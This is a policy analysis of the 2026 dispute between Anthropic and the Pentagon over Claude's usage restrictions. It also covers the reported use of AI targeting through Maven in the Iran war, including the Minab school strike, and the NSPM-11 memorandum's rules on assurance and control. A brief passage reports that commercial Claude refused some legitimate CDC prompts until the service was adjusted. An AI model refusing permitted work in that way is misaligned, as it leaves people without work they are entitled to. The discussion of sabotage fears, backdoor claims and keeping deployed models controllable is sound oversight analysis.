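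Judge Lin of the California court found no basis for the fear of sabotage. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. An update requires replacing the whole model with a new version that the Pentagon has tested and approved. The government dropped its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, leaving distrust of the company as its remaining reason.

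Lin concluded that the law is directed at covert attacks and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. Lin also held that the sanctions violated due process and unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, citing their timing, the day after Amodei's statement, and Michael's memo, which mentioned the company's conduct in the press. Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures were not available, but the district court found no sign that the Pentagon had considered any. Lin stressed that the department remains free to choose another vendor.

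The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the 2018 act. In April, the court had declined to suspend the designation during a war, describing the financial harm to one company as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with good intentions, but reasoned that the company trains each new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever.

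Judge Henderson dissented. The act lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so Henderson read it as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit. On that reading, the act would not cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict over the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

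The majority's point about new versions is stronger than Michael's claim about a mid-operation shutdown, but it applies to every supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models, and the Pentagon relies on its own tests to detect unwelcome changes in those models too. Anthropic differed from the others because it had publicly announced which uses it would not permit.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had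 favored the executive branch. There was no sign of a decision by early December, so Claude remained excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

The government's conduct has been less consistent. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, and that OMB was preparing to let civilian agencies use it.

### The argument over who decides

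The Pentagon's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused them of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin summarized the department's position as a claim that it, rather than a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

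Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei acknowledged in February that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. In a March statement, Anthropic described its two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions. The central question is whether banning a whole category of use in advance interferes in operations. It does if a commander wants to do what the ban covers in the middle of a war and has no other model available, but not if the military has no plans to do it.

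The Pentagon also argues that its operations require certainty. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition. That would be unworkable for a ship's crew facing a missile attack. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer still agreed that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The problem would grow if every supplier wrote its own list, because a planning system that combined several models would be subject to all of their restrictions.

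Anthropic first argues that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, including in unusual cases, and how they fail. Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* adds that the company offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

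A developer is well placed to make this argument because it has seen the model fail in training and testing, but the Pentagon could also check the claim. If realistic tests showed that a model identified targets more accurately than trained soldiers under enemy deception, the argument would be much weaker, and models have been improving quickly. The court's account of the negotiations contains no error rates from either side, so it is little help in judging whether Claude was ready for such a use in early 2026.

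The second argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit where no law covers a use. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully collect millions of public posts, purchased records and camera images, with no statute forbidding it to combine them. Until recently, its staff could have examined only a small fraction of them, but a model could examine them all and compile a profile of every person who appears.

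The law is similarly permissive about weapons. A contract that allows any lawful use would allow an autonomous weapon that had passed the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 or received a waiver.

Anthropic has a weaker claim to set limits on surveillance than on weapons. Its engineers know more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but they have no special authority over how much privacy Americans should give up for security. That is a question for Congress, as Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an essay written with Horowitz. Congress has not yet answered it. The Senate's draft defense act for 2027 would ban some AI surveillance of people in the United States, but until a bill like that passes, removing a company's rule would often leave no specific rule in practice.

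The stakes may have been smaller than the rhetoric suggested. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, and Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission. The two sides were mainly fighting over future uses and the precedent for other suppliers.

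One can also agree with the Pentagon that the military should decide how it uses AI and still think the sanctions were wrong. A government that rejects a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Barring the military's contractors from all business with Anthropic did nothing to secure the military's freedom to use AI as it saw fit. In the same essay, Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

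### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The account of the agreement in the district court's ruling comes from Amodei, a competitor. In a leaked internal message, he described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to, and dismissed it as "safety theater". Amodei later apologized for the message, which he said he had written within a few hours of the president's post. The message is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards work, but it suggests that OpenAI tried to keep some technical control while accepting terms that Anthropic had rejected.

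For xAI and Google, the January memorandum is a better guide than anything in the litigation. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes Pentagon plans to put xAI's model Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language for every AI services contract by July, and he told Amodei that the department's other vendors would never have a veto over it. The eight companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May therefore presumably accepted that language or something close to it. A contract could still include further promises about surveillance or human control, but promises that only repeat existing law and policy add little to the word "lawful".

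Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.

Technical safeguards can work where a contract term cannot. Anthropic protects its commercial models by training them to behave as intended, running software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and imposing a usage policy. On Claude Gov, this software is much weaker. It gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called the ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance "purely contractual".

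OpenAI's safety layer may be able to block requests, which Anthropic's two prohibitions could not do. But blocking a lawful request would conflict with a contract that permits any lawful use, so a supplier on those terms can probably block only requests that are unlawful or that the Pentagon has agreed to block. Automatic refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service so that the agency could do its work.

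The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes technical safeguards riskier for suppliers. The majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude as a way to manipulate the product and deny its function, regardless of motive. A company that trained its model to refuse certain military tasks would fit that description better than one that only prohibited those tasks by contract. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

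### What a usage policy can do as a safety rule

A usage policy can quickly fill a gap in government rules. Anthropic barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance without waiting for Congress or OMB, and its terms applied to national security systems that the civilian rules exclude. The terms also gave the Pentagon's lawyers and contractors a written reason to object if someone proposed a prohibited use. It is unknown whether anyone ever did object, and the military had apparently never tried to use Claude for either purpose.

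The greatest weakness is that the supplier usually cannot see a breach. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and the department runs the company's models on networks that outsiders cannot enter. Anthropic seems to have discussed the Venezuela operation only because it was in contact with a contractor. If an analyst at a classified terminal used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic would need a leak, a press report or a candid customer to find out.

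Even a supplier that learned of a breach would have limited remedies. It could protest, decline to renew the contract or seek damages, but it could not switch the model off. Anthropic's position was weaker because the Pentagon used Claude through partner platforms, and the partners were the ones that had agreed to the usage policy. A company in that position usually has no direct contract with the government to sue on, so any claim would probably be against its own business partner, which has a strong interest in keeping the Pentagon as a customer.

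A usage policy also does not require anyone to test the permitted uses. Anthropic's terms would have barred the military from letting Claude choose and attack targets on its own, but they set no accuracy standard for a target list that Claude drafts for an officer. When soldiers and analysts use a language model, the errors that matter are mostly in work the supplier allows.

The litigation produced some evidence that the Pentagon tests models anyway. According to an Anthropic declaration that the government did not contest and partly relied on, the department and outside cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work. The company had an interest in showing that its product was safe, and the declaration does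 not include any results or a passing score. It is still among the clearest public descriptions of how the military checks a frontier model before using it on its systems. However, it describes a practice rather than a requirement, and Hegseth's 30-day target for new models gives officials a reason to shorten the testing.

The parties can also negotiate away a usage policy without telling the public. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the talks over GenAI.mil, and nothing prevented it from giving up the last two. Another company can start with looser terms. Suppliers now have less bargaining power than in January, because Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their models.

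## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon had six months to phase the model out, and US forces reportedly used it in a targeting system called Maven from the first day of the war. The war is the best public example of a frontier model being used in a system that OMB's rules exempt, although most of the details come from anonymous officials.

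### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. According to Democracy Now!, Google was an early partner but withdrew after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over. Every regional command now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that a March 2026 Pentagon memo set out plans to give the system the stable funding of a "program of record".

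Maven combines surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data in one program. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how US forces used Maven to plan the Iran campaign. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) add details. The table compares these reports with the six phases of US targeting doctrine listed in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

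| Phase | Maven's reported part |
|---|---|
| Commander's objectives and guidance | None reported |
| Developing and prioritizing targets | Suggests targets, gives coordinates and ranks them by importance |
| Matching weapons to targets | Helps staff choose munitions |
| Commander's decision | Presents information; a person decides |
| Planning and carrying out the mission | Lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days |
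| Assessing the result | AI tools evaluate the strike |

Accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarizes documents and that Maven draws on the results. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters for testing because a tool that summarizes documents needs to be tested for omissions and invented facts, while one that proposes targets also needs to be tested for how often its proposals are wrong.

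*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 data that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. This is one of the few public figures on the system's performance, but Maven has changed since 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to how it performed in Iran.

US forces reportedly carried out about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. By March 11 they had hit 5,500 targets, about 460 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". A former official told the Post that staff nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a three-star commander usually approves them. A commander who approved 1,000 targets individually in one day would have had about 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Any careful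 checking must have been done earlier, by the staff who built the lists. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. The building had once belonged to the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but walls had separated it from the base for about ten years. Officials soon told reporters that a preliminary inquiry pointed to a US strike based on outdated intelligence. Reports differ on why nobody corrected the data and on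 what AI contributed.

The Post's sources said the school was on a US target list, and one said the military had identified it as a factory. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as part of the base, and Central Command officers reportedly drew up coordinates from that entry without checking it against current imagery. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database.

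Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They said the base was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search turned up the school. That is a reasonable point about AI's capabilities, but it doesn't show what Maven did.

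In September, Bloomberg described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes the review as finding that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline therefore overstates the finding. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The claim that a human made the final call is the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, not a finding.

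These accounts are compatible. Maven may have recommended the site because the old database listed it, and reviewers may then have trusted the recommendation. In that case, people made the original mistake, and reliance on the software helped it go uncorrected. But the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms this.

Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Post in March. Palantir later said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was emphasizing civilian protection. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His uncertainty is plausible because Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks its models.

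The government has said very little officially. According to ProPublica, Trump told reporters on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran". The military opened a formal investigation that month, but by June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base, according to Airwars. Cooper has denied that US munitions were involved in 38 other cases of damage to Iranian schools and health facilities, but his denial did not cover Minab.

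Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before November 3, although the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released it in late November.

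Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven generated the target or retrieved it from a list, or whether Claude processed any document about the school. They also do not know how the Pentagon had tested the system or whether it showed users how old the imagery was.

### OMB's rules and the 2024 framework

Maven helps commanders direct forces and, with Claude, processes classified information. It is therefore almost certainly a national security system, and M-25-21 did not apply to it.

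The strike does not prove that this exemption caused harm. Even agencies that M-25-21 covers had until April 3, five weeks after the strike, to document its minimum practices. Testing might not have exposed the problem, since a system that accurately processes a wrong database entry can pass many tests. To find this weakness, testers would have had to plant outdated entries among the real ones and see whether Maven flagged them or its users noticed. M-25-21 calls for tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, but that may not have led anyone to try this.

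The 2024 national security framework was a better fit, and the White House did not rescind it until June. Its ban on estimating casualties without rigorous testing would have applied if Maven produced such estimates, but no public account mentions any. The AI uses it presumed to be high-impact mostly involved judgments about people, such as labeling someone a terrorist, and did not cover targeting a building abroad.

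That leaves the framework's general definition, under which AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could significantly endanger safety. A decision to launch a missile strike clearly could do so. The Pentagon might have argued that Maven's output was not a principal basis because officers and lawyers vetted every target. This would be convincing for a site analysts had recently re-examined, but much less so for one they approved based on an old entry and a software recommendation. If Bloomberg's account of overreliance is right, Maven's use at Minab was probably high-impact.

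The framework's minimum practices, including measures against overreliance, would then have applied unless the Pentagon's chief AI officer waived them. The framework kept inventories and waiver justifications from the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon classified Maven as high-impact, or whether it followed, waived or ignored the practices.

### Whether Maven escapes the weapons directive

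Directive 3000.09 applies more readily to the Tomahawk cruise missiles than to the software that helped choose their target. The missiles apparently flew to the coordinates that officers had given them, so more testing of the missiles would not have revealed that the coordinates belonged to a school.

As advisory software, Maven most naturally falls outside the directive. But the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system to include a weapon's related equipment, which arguably covers software that produces coordinates for a missile. Under that reading, the combined system would be semi-autonomous and would need realistic testing, though not senior review. Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon reads the directive this way.

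A defense official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". This identifies who is to blame for a bad strike, but not who must check the tool beforehand. Deptula, who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, made a similar distinction in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and AI that controls it. That distinction is hard to maintain when a reviewer has too little time or information to challenge the software's output.

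Allied standards are not much more specific. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles did call on it to test Maven, but it has not published any test results from the war.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict applied to every strike, whatever software the planners used. Just Security's analysis sets out the main duties. Forces may attack only military objectives, and must presume that a school is civilian if in doubt. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and must avoid attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that contains the detailed rules on verification, but states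 widely regard those rules as binding custom, according to the article.

Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available. A missile crew under attack can check less than staff planning a strike on a fixed building. Just Security finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with the duty to take feasible precautions, because unclassified satellite imagery already showed the school. Amnesty International (2026) concluded more firmly that the United States broke the law by failing to take all such precautions.

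All of these duties fall on people. The law sets no accuracy threshold for targeting software and requires no impact assessment, so a military would not break it merely by failing to test Maven. Failing to test could still lead indirectly to a violation, because an officer who relies on a tool without knowing how often it is wrong, or how old its data are, will struggle to show that they did everything feasible. Corn, who teaches at American University's law school, made a related point about autonomous systems, telling KTVZ that a commander needs a level of confidence that the system will stay within the law.

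AI could also affect how a mistaken attack is judged legally. The United States holds that an attack is lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. A clear recommendation from a trusted system might make a false belief look more reasonable. Just Security warns that AI may have "laundered" an old error into the strike package, giving the error a false air of confidence. But an officer who knew that Maven drew on unverified entries would have less excuse for trusting it.

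Enforcement is difficult. Just Security considers a war crimes prosecution unlikely on the evidence then available, because prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission later cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The disagreement depends largely on what commanders knew, which the unpublished report might clarify. Just Security considers a military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic because it requires only negligence. But that charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it could not be brought against a civilian analyst or a software engineer at a supplier.

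Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a much stricter limit, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until governments have rules on data and human control, including limits on speed and scale. A moratorium would be far easier to check than a duty to do what is feasible. But depending on what counts as "the basis" for a decision, it might also discourage tools that could catch errors like the one at Minab, such as software that compares old and new satellite images of a target.

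### The revised targeting doctrine

The most specific rules on verification are in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60. According to Just Security, it requires current target data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so that officers do not accept a database label without checking it. As written, these requirements cover the reported error at Minab better than any AI rule does.

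The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, while the Minab investigation was under way. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report, based on internal documents, that the revision opens the way to greater use of AI in choosing targets. According to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of the reporting by the Russian state agency Sputnik, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. According to the same summary, the doctrine also states that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

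A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said the changes came from a comprehensive multiyear study, which suggests the Pentagon did not write them in response to Minab. The passages on AI, as these outlets describe them, discuss a possible future and do not authorize AI to start attacks now. The outlets do not report whether the new version keeps the requirements for current data and all-source review.

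## The June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026, while the Pentagon was still investigating the Minab strike. It replaced Biden's NSM-25 and its accompanying framework. The new memorandum requires military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to keep control of the systems they adopt, but it leaves most of the detailed safety rules for other officials to write.

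NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", which means the Pentagon, the intelligence community, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has another national security role. Because the scope depends mainly on the agency, the memorandum's general duties extend to the hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI tool to screen job applicants on an ordinary unclassified network. Neither M-25-21 nor the 2024 framework required minimum practices for that tool. However, the detailed policy that NSPM-11 orders will cover only AI in national security systems, so the agency will probably still have no specific rules for the tool.

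### The four pillars

Section 2 sets out the policy under four headings. Under *adoption*, agencies must identify missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying it, and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". NSPM-11 does not define an unnecessary barrier, so a program manager could treat a three-month test as one, or as part of the rigorous testing that the memorandum also requires.

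Under *adaptation*, agencies must use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and choose products suited to their intended use. If security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customize one or build their own. They should share these technologies across the enterprise where possible. Sharing saves money, but it can lead to a model being used for tasks that its original testers never considered.

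*Assurance* contains most of the safety requirements. Agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operates within the law and government policy. They must carry out "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. They must also prevent companies and adversaries from disabling systems that a mission depends on.

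Under *accountability*, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties. The surveillance ban adds little because it covers only what other rules already forbid, not the lawful profiling of Americans that worried Anthropic.

The first and third pillars can conflict in practice. Trump signed an executive order on AI security three days before NSPM-11. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?*, an analysis by government-contracts lawyers, argues that the two documents give companies and agencies competing instructions.

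### How the memorandum defines a trustworthy system

Section 6 defines the four qualities that AI systems must have. The last column of the table shows how a tester might apply each definition to a model that summarizes intercepted messages.

| Quality | Definition | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Count the errors in summaries of ordinary messages |
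| Robustness | It maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions | Try slang, garbled text and messages written to mislead it |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | Tell it to flag every doubtful translation, and see whether it does |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results, and take corrective action | Trace a bad summary to its source and stop the model |

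These definitions are a reasonable basis for a test plan, but they contain no thresholds. No language model works "without failure", so each agency will have to decide how many errors it can accept. Steerability also has a drawback, since a highly steerable model would carry out a mistaken instruction as readily as a sound one. NSPM-11 does not specify whose objectives count, though Nguyen takes them to be the commander's.

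The testing requirement mentions only one of the four defined qualities, reliability. Testing is meant to assure "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability", three of which (confidentiality, integrity and availability) are the traditional goals of cybersecurity. An agency must still ensure that a system's design is robust, steerable and controllable, but it could argue that a supplier's documentation is enough to show this.

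### What took effect and what remained to be written

The repeal of NSM-25, the general duties in section 2, and an order to end contracts with certain suppliers all took effect immediately. An official who fielded a model without any testing would therefore violate NSPM-11, but one who tried a few dozen prompts could claim to have complied, at least until more specific rules appeared.

The main deadlines fell on September 3 and October 3, which were 90 and 120 days after Trump signed the memorandum.

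| Due in 2026 | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of Defense |
| September 3 | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB director |
| September 3 | Issue a classified annex | Not specified |
| September 3 | Plan access to advanced computing, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and OMB director |
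| October 3 | Speed up purchasing of advanced models from several suppliers | Secretary of Defense, Director of National Intelligence, heads of agencies with intelligence elements |
| October 3 | Develop an AI risk and assurance strategy with baseline security practices | Secretary of Defense, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director |
| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing national security AI | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence |
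| October 3 | Develop a training curriculum | Secretary of Defense and Director of National Intelligence |

By early December, three months after the deadline, officials had published neither the governance policy nor an update of the weapons directive. They may have missed the deadline, or they may have issued the policy without releasing it, since NSPM-11 does not require publication. The annex is classified, so it would not be public even if it were finished. It is also unclear whether the agencies finished the assurance strategy and the test methods. White House officials review both before publication, and the test methods need only be published "where appropriate".

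The delay affects other policies too. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others must revise their own AI rules once the new guidance exists, and review them every year. Until then, the status of their older rules is uncertain. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance", which clearly includes the 2024 framework. It might also include the instructions that each department was supposed to write under the framework. But the order to update existing policies suggests that at least some remain in force.

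The test methods could be the most useful of these documents. With a shared method, agencies could compare their results for the same model and check whether a new version had become worse at its work. However, a standard method only describes how to run a test, so another rule has to require the test and specify who may use a model that fails. The baseline practices could leave out accuracy, because NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability.

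The Pentagon may also lack the staff to apply new rules. Its chief digital and AI office has primary responsibility for responsible AI use across the department. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled only three of ten authorized positions for this work as of February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI at that time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. Individual programs can test their own systems, but three people cannot check much of that work. GAO recommended that the office fix its staffing and clarify roles in the forum where officials are supposed to resolve problems with responsible AI.

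The White House may revise its approach again before this work is complete. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report would be due in early February 2027.

### Matching the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate"

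One instruction in NSPM-11 could restore much of what the repeal removed. The governance policy "should maximize consistency" with the AI rules for other government systems, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". On a generous reading, the hypothetical targeting cell would have much the same duties as the Department of Veterans Affairs. But the policy's drafters can omit anything they consider inappropriate, and "should" is weaker than the "shall" that the memorandum uses for firm orders.

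The choice of drafters also matters because three of the four members of the Committee on National Security Systems lead military or intelligence organizations that will have to follow the policy. The fourth is the OMB director, who issues the policy jointly with the committee. NSPM-11 requires the drafters to consult the intelligence agencies, but not privacy officers, Congress or the public.

Five of the seven minimum practices in M-25-21 would transfer easily to national security AI, because testing, impact assessments, monitoring, training and human oversight can be done in secret. It would be harder to offer appeals to people who do not know they are under surveillance, or to invite public comments on a classified tool. An agency could still offer appeals to its own employees, as the 2024 framework did, and let an official with a security clearance review other cases.

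The policy's value would also depend on which other parts of M-25-21 the drafters copied. If they kept the presumption that AI used for attack is high-impact, the targeting cell would have to test its model or get a waiver. If they kept the exemption for pilot programs, an agency could avoid the requirements for many systems by running them as experiments, and NSPM-11 encourages experimentation. The drafters would also have to decide who receives waiver reports, because sending the reports only to the official who wanted the system would defeat their purpose.

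Such an instruction has produced real requirements before. In 2024, NSM-25 called for consistency with OMB's rules, and the framework's testing rules closely resembled those in M-24-10. But the Biden White House published the framework on the same day as NSM-25, while NSPM-11 repealed the old rules before replacing them, which left agencies without specific requirements to follow.

### What changed from the 2024 framework

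NSPM-11 covers more AI than the framework but says much less about what agencies must do.

| | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, with no waivers | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact AI | A general definition and a list of presumed uses | None; the governance policy may add them |
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use | "Rigorous" testing for all AI, without details |
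| Impact assessments | Required for high-impact AI | Not mentioned |
| Waivers | Chief AI officers could waive the minimum practices for up to a year and had to tell the White House within three days | Agencies may keep a barred supplier for up to a year and must tell the White House within 30 days |
| Public record | Yearly waiver totals and, as far as secrecy allowed, oversight reports | None required |
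| Supplier control over deployed models | No specific rule | Agencies must prevent it |

The repeal mattered most where the framework went further than existing law. NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the framework's ban on using AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing, or to its limits on using AI to infer emotions and religious beliefs. An analyst may now issue an intelligence report based solely on AI output without warning readers, unless another rule forbids it. NSPM-11 also omits the framework's requirement that humans be involved in nuclear decisions, though separate nuclear policies may still impose one.

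Federal employees also lost the notice and human review promised in the framework. M-25-21 still provides for review and appeal when a personnel tool runs on the Pentagon's ordinary systems, but not when the same tool runs on a classified network.

NSPM-11 requires testing across the enterprise, whether or not a use is high-impact. On paper, this is an improvement for less sensitive uses, such as summarizing reports for an analyst. Its practical effect depends on how much testing the agencies consider rigorous.

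The waiver provisions also show a change in priorities. NSPM-11 specifies which officials to notify, and by when, if an agency keeps a supplier that has broken the policy. It has no such procedure for an agency that uses an inadequately tested model. The governance policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements", which could eventually fill that gap.

### Control over deployed models

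The third pillar requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on. They must also ensure that no one can disable, degrade or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract terms "or other means".

This rule in NSPM-11 covers what a company is able to do, which makes it stricter than a ban on misconduct. A contract can forbid a supplier from switching off a model, but if the model runs on the supplier's own servers, staff there can still close an account or replace the model. A cautious agency might therefore insist on running the model on a network that the supplier cannot reach. Claude Gov already met that condition, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case.

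The memorandum's wording leaves doubt about what needs approval. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" could apply only to material modifications, in which case a supplier must never be able to disable a system, even with permission. Under the White House's reading in its fact sheet, disabling, degrading and modifying all need "prior approval". This reading is more practical, since the government might want a supplier's help to shut down a hosted model in an emergency.

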